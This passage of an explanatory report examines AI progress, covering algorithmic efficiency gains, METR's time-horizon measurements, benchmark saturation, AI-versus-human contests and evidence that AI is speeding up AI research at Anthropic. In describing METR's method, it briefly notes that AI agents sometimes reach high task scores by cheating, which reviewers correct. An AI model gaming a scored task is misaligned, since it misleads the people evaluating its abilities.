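Each tenfold increase in compute thus multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. Within the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. The benefit of the small improvements barely changed with scale, because a transformer with older components improved at nearly the same rate as a modern one.

A second change, training on more data relative to model size, also mattered more at large scale. Following guidance that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, developers had put most of their extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only about 1.7 tokens per parameter, far fewer than the roughly 20 that DeepMind later recommended based on its experiments. Because developers who followed the 2020 guidance increased parameters much faster than data, the waste grew with the size of the training run.

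Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to 1.3×10^22 operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total works out to a gain of about 2.1-fold a year over 11 years. At 10^16 operations, the gain over the decade might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected from Moore's law. Developers with the most compute have therefore benefited far more from the new methods than university researchers who train small models.

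The total is very uncertain, because the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations and the extrapolation covers another factor of 100,000. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction puts the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTMs. The conclusion that two changes account for most of the gain is better supported, since it held in all the variations that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

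But GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain any of the 700-fold gain since 2019. The experiments cover methods only up to 2023 and do not test better data. They also count arithmetic operations, so they miss improvements that make the same operations run faster. Newer methods, better data and faster execution could each have contributed to the GPT-2 result, which suggests that progress at a modest scale has been faster than the experiments imply.

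### What if compute stopped growing?

When the benefit of a method depends on scale, efficiency can appear to rise without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. If developers train each new model with more compute, the models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2-fold. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline.

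This matters for self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition has to work without growth in compute. Forecasters usually assume that capability depends on C = A·T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. In that case, better algorithms can replace any amount of missing compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T)·T

The minimum means that algorithms better than the available compute can exploit bring no further benefit. Some made-up numbers show the difference:

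| Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | Capability if C = A·T | Capability if C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

In the last column, a tenfold improvement in algorithms, from 100 to 1,000, does not raise capability while compute is fixed. When compute then doubles, capability quadruples. A researcher using the usual formula would divide capability by compute and conclude that algorithmic efficiency had doubled from 100 to 200, even though the algorithms were the same in both years.

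If the real relationship is even partly like this, a pause in compute growth would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and AI researchers working with fixed compute would eventually run out of useful improvements. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected more compute every year. If compute were fixed, human or AI researchers would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

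A shortage of compute could also make new methods harder to find. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and test. An invention as valuable as the transformer might look mediocre in a small experiment. A commenter on Josephson's piece replied that careful research could in principle predict a large gain at scale even if small tests showed no benefit. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, though it is unclear how well this works for the largest models.

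No developer has held its compute fixed to measure how much progress comes from better algorithms. The closest test is the period after GPT-4, when most leading models kept improving with only modestly more training compute. Epoch AI thinks better data is a more likely explanation for this improvement than algorithms whose benefits depend on scale.

### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

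The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what is called algorithmic progress is progress in data. The usual estimates cannot rule this out, because they count all progress that compute does not explain as progress in methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate better use of data from better data.

Epoch AI gives an example of the puzzle that Millidge's claim could solve. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency rose 10-fold each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet both models are transformers, and the differences in their design seem too small to explain such a gain.

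The data, by contrast, changed a great deal. Early developers used largely unfiltered web pages, while recent ones filter their text heavily and add synthetic examples of the tasks they want a model to perform. They also pay a lot for data. Surge AI, which supplies AI companies with training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

Model-written data can produce especially large savings in training compute. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate another. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model with about 3% of the training compute. This figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT. If researchers count only the compute used for the final model, they will credit better methods with some savings that depended on compute used earlier to train another model.

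Distillation cannot explain all of the measured progress, since Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models and still estimated a sixfold gain per year. Better selection of web pages may not explain all of it either. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which one carefully filtered collection was 10 times as efficient as earlier data, but most older collections were within a factor of three of one another. If Millidge is right, much of the remaining gain probably comes from synthetic data and from the examples and practice tasks used later in training. Epoch AI concludes that data and scale-dependent algorithms both matter, but that neither clearly accounts for the full rate of progress.

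The distinction affects how long progress can last. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering web text is a one-time gain, because developers can remove the bad pages only once. They are more optimistic about practice tasks, which AI systems could help design.

### The falling price of running models

Prices are another way to estimate algorithmic progress. Companies charge for each token that a model reads or writes, so researchers can track the lowest price for a fixed level of performance. A 2025 analysis by Cottier and others, which Chan and colleagues cite, found that these prices had fallen rapidly, but at different rates for different tasks.

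Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower prices, so researchers have to remove their effects. Suppose a given level of performance became 4.5 times cheaper in a year, while chips delivered 1.5 times as much calculation per dollar. If profit margins stayed the same, better methods would account for the remaining factor of 3. "Price of Progress", a study by Gundlach and others quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, made this correction for hardware. To reduce distortion from changes in competition, it used only open models, which many companies can offer. It estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3-fold a year.

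This is close to several of the estimates for training, but it measures something different. A small model trained on extra text, for example, takes little compute to run but a lot to train for its size. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat the efficiency of running models as a separate quantity, which directly affects how many artificial researchers a company could run. If this efficiency tripled every year, the same chips could do 243 times as much of the same work after five years.

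A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower price per task. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They need much less training compute for the same performance but, as Gundlach and colleagues note, cost substantially more to run. A measure based only on training would include the benefit but not the extra cost.

Estimates of training efficiency also leave out the compute used to find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went mostly into experiments and unreleased models. A new method can greatly reduce the compute needed for a final run and still take more compute to discover than it saves on that run.

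Finally, efficiency is the ratio of the compute two methods need to reach the same performance, so it can be measured only when both can reach it. If an older method stops improving at some level no matter how much compute it uses, the ratio has no finite value beyond that level. An invention that makes a task possible for the first time may therefore be missing from these estimates, even if it matters more than another 2-fold saving in compute.

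## How fast are AI abilities rising compared with human abilities?

Comparing how fast AI and human abilities are rising requires a scale that covers both, and the familiar scores don't provide one. IQ scores only rank people against one another, and benchmarks stop measuring progress once AI systems score near the maximum.

### The missing scale

Benchmark scores are hard to interpret even before they saturate. Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount every year, and its yearly scores follow the S-shaped curve typical of such tests: 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Progress seems to speed up and then stall, although ability is rising steadily.

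Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts benchmark scores with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same difference anywhere on the thermometer, but one more point on a benchmark can be a trivial improvement or a very large one. In making scientific breakthroughs, for example, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding matters more than any later gain in the success rate. Lewis therefore concludes, much as Ord does, that benchmarks can usually rank models correctly but can't show how fast AI is improving.

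### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. It expresses a model's ability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks that a program can score. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours.
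2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it got a high score by cheating, and correct those scores.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where P is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and s determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If s is 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon for 80% success is then one hour, a quarter of its horizon for 50% success.

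A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. For example, METR initially estimated GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

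METR times people who are new to each task. Someone who already knows a company's software could finish many of the tasks sooner, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. In January 2026, METR expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. On the expanded test, GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached five hours and 20 minutes in November 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

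By May 2026 the test had become too easy, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore used new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

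| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7-fold |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. The table does not show a further speed-up during 2026, because the 3.6-month doubling time is slightly longer than the 2.9 months METR estimated in January. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show a slowdown either.

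The horizon is measured in human time, so if people learned to do every task twice as fast, the horizon of an unchanged model would halve. American workers' output per hour has grown by about 2% a year in the long run. At that pace, people would take 35 years to double their speed. They would have to become ten times faster every year to cancel out the horizon's present growth.

### How reliable are the horizons?

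The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the length of the others. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the November test are also estimates. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

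*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, tested how much errors in the human timings could matter. METR's original method leaves out failed human attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope.

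If the error in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people grows with task length, it would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to its more skilled people. In that case, an ordinary professional would need even longer for those tasks than METR assumes, and the true time horizons of recent models would be longer and growing faster than METR estimates.

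Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found from the results of 26 models that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easy range between 2023 and early 2025, which could explain some of the apparent speed-up in 2024, but not the growth since then, because difficulty rises steadily again for tasks above 30 minutes.

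The length of the horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's idea to another benchmark, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, about three times METR's figure. Horizons on that benchmark double every 4.8 months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths in fields as different as self-driving and computer use. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share the chart often imply that models will soon replace much of the office workforce. METR also rejects that inference, because most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

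### Broader tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on a wider range of tests. Epoch AI uses it to combine many benchmarks into one scale, following the approach of Ho, Denain and colleagues, in which

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A statistical program finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Models from different years can then be placed on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The index is logarithmic, like an Elo rating, so on any one benchmark each extra point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor.

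The best models' ECI has risen about twice as fast since early 2024 as it did before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a version of WeirdML without external tools. METR estimates that the pace of progress in Anthropic's models has since roughly doubled again. ECI compares models only with one another, so it doesn't measure how far they are from human abilities. Lewis's objection also applies to ECI, since equal increases in the odds of a correct answer need not be equal increases in usefulness.

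AI models saturated some of the hardest individual benchmarks within a year or two. Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

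Humanity's Last Exam is a test of expert-level questions from many academic subjects. In the paper that introduced it (Phan and colleagues, 2025), the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 could use tools, which may explain part of the increase. Human experts did not become noticeably better at such questions in the same two years.

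### Contests with people

Direct contests avoid the problem of scales because people and models do the same work. In Wijk and colleagues' 2024 experiments, experts overtook AI agents when both had eight hours or more. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses which experiments to run, an ability in which people seemed more likely to keep their lead. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so the test measured the choice of experiments rather than programming skill. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. This efficiency has doubled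 about every three months since December 2025.

Forecasting also requires judgment, and nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that on questions from May to August, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. In September 2026, AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

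The most striking results are in mathematics, where models have solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, the model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample was very quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

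In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, a combined running time of about 100 years. How much of the idea came from people is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

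Then, on November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge worked with Claude and guided the approach until, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

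Comparing working times is no longer very informative for problems like these, because nobody knows how long a person would have needed to find a proof that mathematicians had not found in 167 years. But the results show that models can contribute decisively at the limits of human knowledge, at least where a computer can check the steps of a long argument.

### Where people are still ahead

METR's November tests also included work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The test designs are improving, however, as METR rated models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates some, including Opus 5.5, "borderline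 above the bar".

Models also do poorly at predicting which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human judge. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. Wang (2026) repeated the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored close to 50%, and one scored lower. A score below chance on so few questions may be bad luck, but there is no sign that newer models are better at judging research proposals.

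Opus 5.5 beat the experts at choosing experiments in TasteVal, which seems to contradict this result. But in TasteVal a bad choice soon produces a disappointing result and the model can try something else, whereas in TASTE it has to judge an idea that nobody tests. Experts also often disagree about such ideas, as the human figure of 77% shows, so TASTE has no certain answers to train on.

AI models fail at some tasks that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) collected 544 simple questions, starting from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted only if the model was right on repeated tries and on close variants. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with those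 than with text.

Small error rates matter more as work gets longer. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, has only a 54% chance of completing 20 steps without an error. Recent agents do much better on long programming tasks because they can run the program, see that it fails and correct it, but they have no such signal when they misread a chart.

### Does progress on checkable tasks carry over?

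In comparisons so far, machines have mostly done better than people when the work can be checked quickly, and worse when it can't. Reinforcement learning also works best on checkable tasks, which are only part of most jobs and of research.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* examined how well the company's agents do work that its employees give them. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs models. The 46% success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a time horizon of around two hours on real work, less than a tenth of the 27 hours that public models reach on METR's tasks.

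Epoch AI found a similar difference when it tested six models on tasks from its own everyday work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

The investor and author Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that the popular trend lines are badly misleading. By Naam's calculation, agents at Google reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes, and agents at OpenAI only on tasks of 12 to 16 minutes. METR-style horizons extrapolated from the same models' ECI are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam adds that the real-work horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, machines could keep improving tenfold a year on METR's tasks while their usefulness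 in ordinary work rises much more slowly.

Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation rather than METR's measurements. Naam's extrapolation for the best models on September 1 gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Kinniment and colleagues measured a horizon of about that length at 50% success, and the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

Naam also acknowledges the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. This would greatly affect the 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of requests can't be done, because the data are missing or the idea doesn't work. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones. On the simple curve with s equal to 1, an agent completes 94% of possible tasks when they are a sixteenth as long as its 50% horizon for such tasks, and 80% when they are a quarter as long. The impossible requests would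 therefore make the measured 80% horizon a quarter as long, although the agent was no less able. Employees may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

On a more optimistic reading, ability on real work follows the same trend with a delay. A tenfold gap amounts to 3.3 doublings, which take a year at the rate Kinniment and colleagues found. A hundredfold gap would take two years to close. METR's finding of similar growth in several other fields supports this reading. The forecasting results also support it, because models have caught up with professionals even though nobody can check a forecast when it is made.

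The two readings differ on how fast AI is improving at uncheckable work, and a large gap today fits either. TASTE and Naam's figures from OpenAI suggest slow growth, while METR's ratings of test designs suggest faster growth. None of these covers many tasks or a long period, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

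## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

To test whether AI is speeding up AI research, researchers have to separate the effect of extra staff and chips from AI's uplift, the factor by which using AI raises a person's or a team's output. They can learn little about uplift from figures on how much AI companies use their own models, and company employees' estimates of it are unreliable. Randomized trials provide better evidence, but they are small. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic between August and October 2026.

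### How much of the work does AI do?

AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its contributors each added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in spring 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

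These agent hours are worth less than they seem, because agents often have to wait for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic occur because an agent needs human input. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

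Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Campbell (2026) reports the August figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two cover the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute.

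Claude's 26% share of the work does not measure how much it increased total output. If employees did as much as before and Claude's work was additional, total output would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times what it was. If Claude only took over work that employees then stopped doing, the gain would depend on what they did instead. Neither case includes Claude's help with the other 74%.

### From code to research

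An eightfold increase in code doesn't necessarily mean that research has sped up by the same factor. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and choosing questions, interpreting results and talking to colleagues take the other half. If AI made coding instantaneous but didn't help with the rest, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects of the same kind, with twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code would mean that researchers were also writing a lot of code they used to do without.

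Some of that extra code is useful, because a researcher can run an experiment instead of arguing about what it would show. Economists often model this kind of partial substitution by multiplying the inputs:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But the formula treats every line as equally valuable, and AI tends to use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If today's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the gain in output about 2.1-fold. The gain would be smaller still if many of the new programs had little value.

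Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap among software developers in general. AI raised the developers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise in proportion either, so most of the extra activity never reached users as new software. AI companies may do better, since research code can be useful without being released, but code that runs correctly may still test a worthless idea.

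### Researchers' own estimates

Anthropic has also asked its employees how much faster AI makes them. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median answer was twice as fast with Claude Opus 4.6 and four times as fast with Mythos, its more capable successor. By October 2026, the average answer for the best internal model was about 12 times as fast, based on informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

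Shortly before the announcement of Mythos, *My picture of the present in AI* gave a lower estimate. It put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4-fold at the start of 2026 and 1.6-fold at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later.

METR found that an earlier Anthropic survey on the use of Opus 4.6 provided little evidence about the risk that the model could automate research. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions may have influenced the replies. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's own research had shown that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them, which gave it a more general reason for doubt.

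### Randomized trials

In its early-2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that tasks took experienced open-source developers 19% longer with AI than without it. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

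Those models are obsolete, so the slowdown can't be used to estimate the current uplift. But the gap between perception and measurement is still a good reason to be sceptical of the 12-fold estimate.

METR's *Progress Report* (February 2026) on a follow-up trial suggests that newer models do speed developers up, but the trial's method had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to help so much that they didn't want to risk working without it. The trial therefore missed some of the work with the largest gains, and the true speed-up was probably larger than measured. Many developers had also started to run agents on several tasks at once. If a developer completes three tasks in the same hour, each has taken an hour by the clock, even though the developer has done three times as much work.

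In November 2026, METR tried a design that avoids these problems. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant used AI to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

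This gain comes from replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5, so it excludes any speedup Opus 4.6 already gave over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 had doubled a researcher's speed on such a task, and the two effects multiplied, Fable 5 would make the researcher 3.6 times as fast as without AI. But the pilot had only one task, and a script's running time is easy to measure, so agents can try many changes and keep the ones that work, while much of research doesn't provide such quick feedback.

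### AI that speeds up its own training

Some contributions are specific enough to measure directly. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that searches for better computer programs. The system starts with a working program and an automatic test that scores it. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code, and the system runs and scores each new version. It stores the promising versions in a database and returns some of the best to the models for further changes. People choose the problem and write the test, but the search needs no human judgment.

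AlphaEvolve improved several parts of Google's AI infrastructure. For example, it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, where one job may use up a machine's memory and leave its processors idle, or the reverse. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

It also found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications, the main calculation in training a neural network, into pieces that suit Google's chips. This made the operation 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. In another test, it sped up part of the code for running a transformer by 32.5%. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the design of a future Google chip, and the chip's engineers checked and accepted the change.

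Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, so a Gemini model helped make training Gemini models cheaper. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but the gain was small. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it improves by 1% about every three days. Savings like those on training and scheduling would have to recur many times a year to noticeably speed up progress. AlphaEvolve's results date from 2025, and newer models may contribute more, but companies rarely publish such precise figures.

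### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, measured the progress of the company's models instead of the productivity of its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

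METR's access had limits. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try unreleased models itself, though it did see their benchmark scores. Brinsa notes that METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could first use them, to place released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

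| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold |
| Models from all developers | 1.4-fold |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2-fold; 1.3-fold or 3-fold would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier pace, making nearly two years of progress in one. But the interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include or from assumptions such as how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Such assumptions matter more as models approach a benchmark's maximum score, because how much a model has improved by solving the last questions depends on how much harder they are than the rest. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally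 well, so METR could not rule out the low estimates on statistical grounds.

METR offered two explanations for the 1.4-fold figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its progress, which would mean that part of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Their scores would then be a poor guide to the models' ability, and the lower figure could be misleading.

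The overall judgment also drew on interviews and internal data, and most but not all of the METR team agreed with it. It applies to well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses that it is unclear how far the findings extend to more complex real-world work, where models have so far done worse.

METR then tentatively estimated that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If so, AI would account for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9 in the 1.9-fold figure. Without AI's help, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, so its progress with AI would be about 1.6 times as fast as without it.

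In the interviews, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it was due to AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs of such contributions. If METR is right, the acceleration at Anthropic comes mainly from people who do research with AI's help.

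### What Anthropic kept secret

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of training and details about possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

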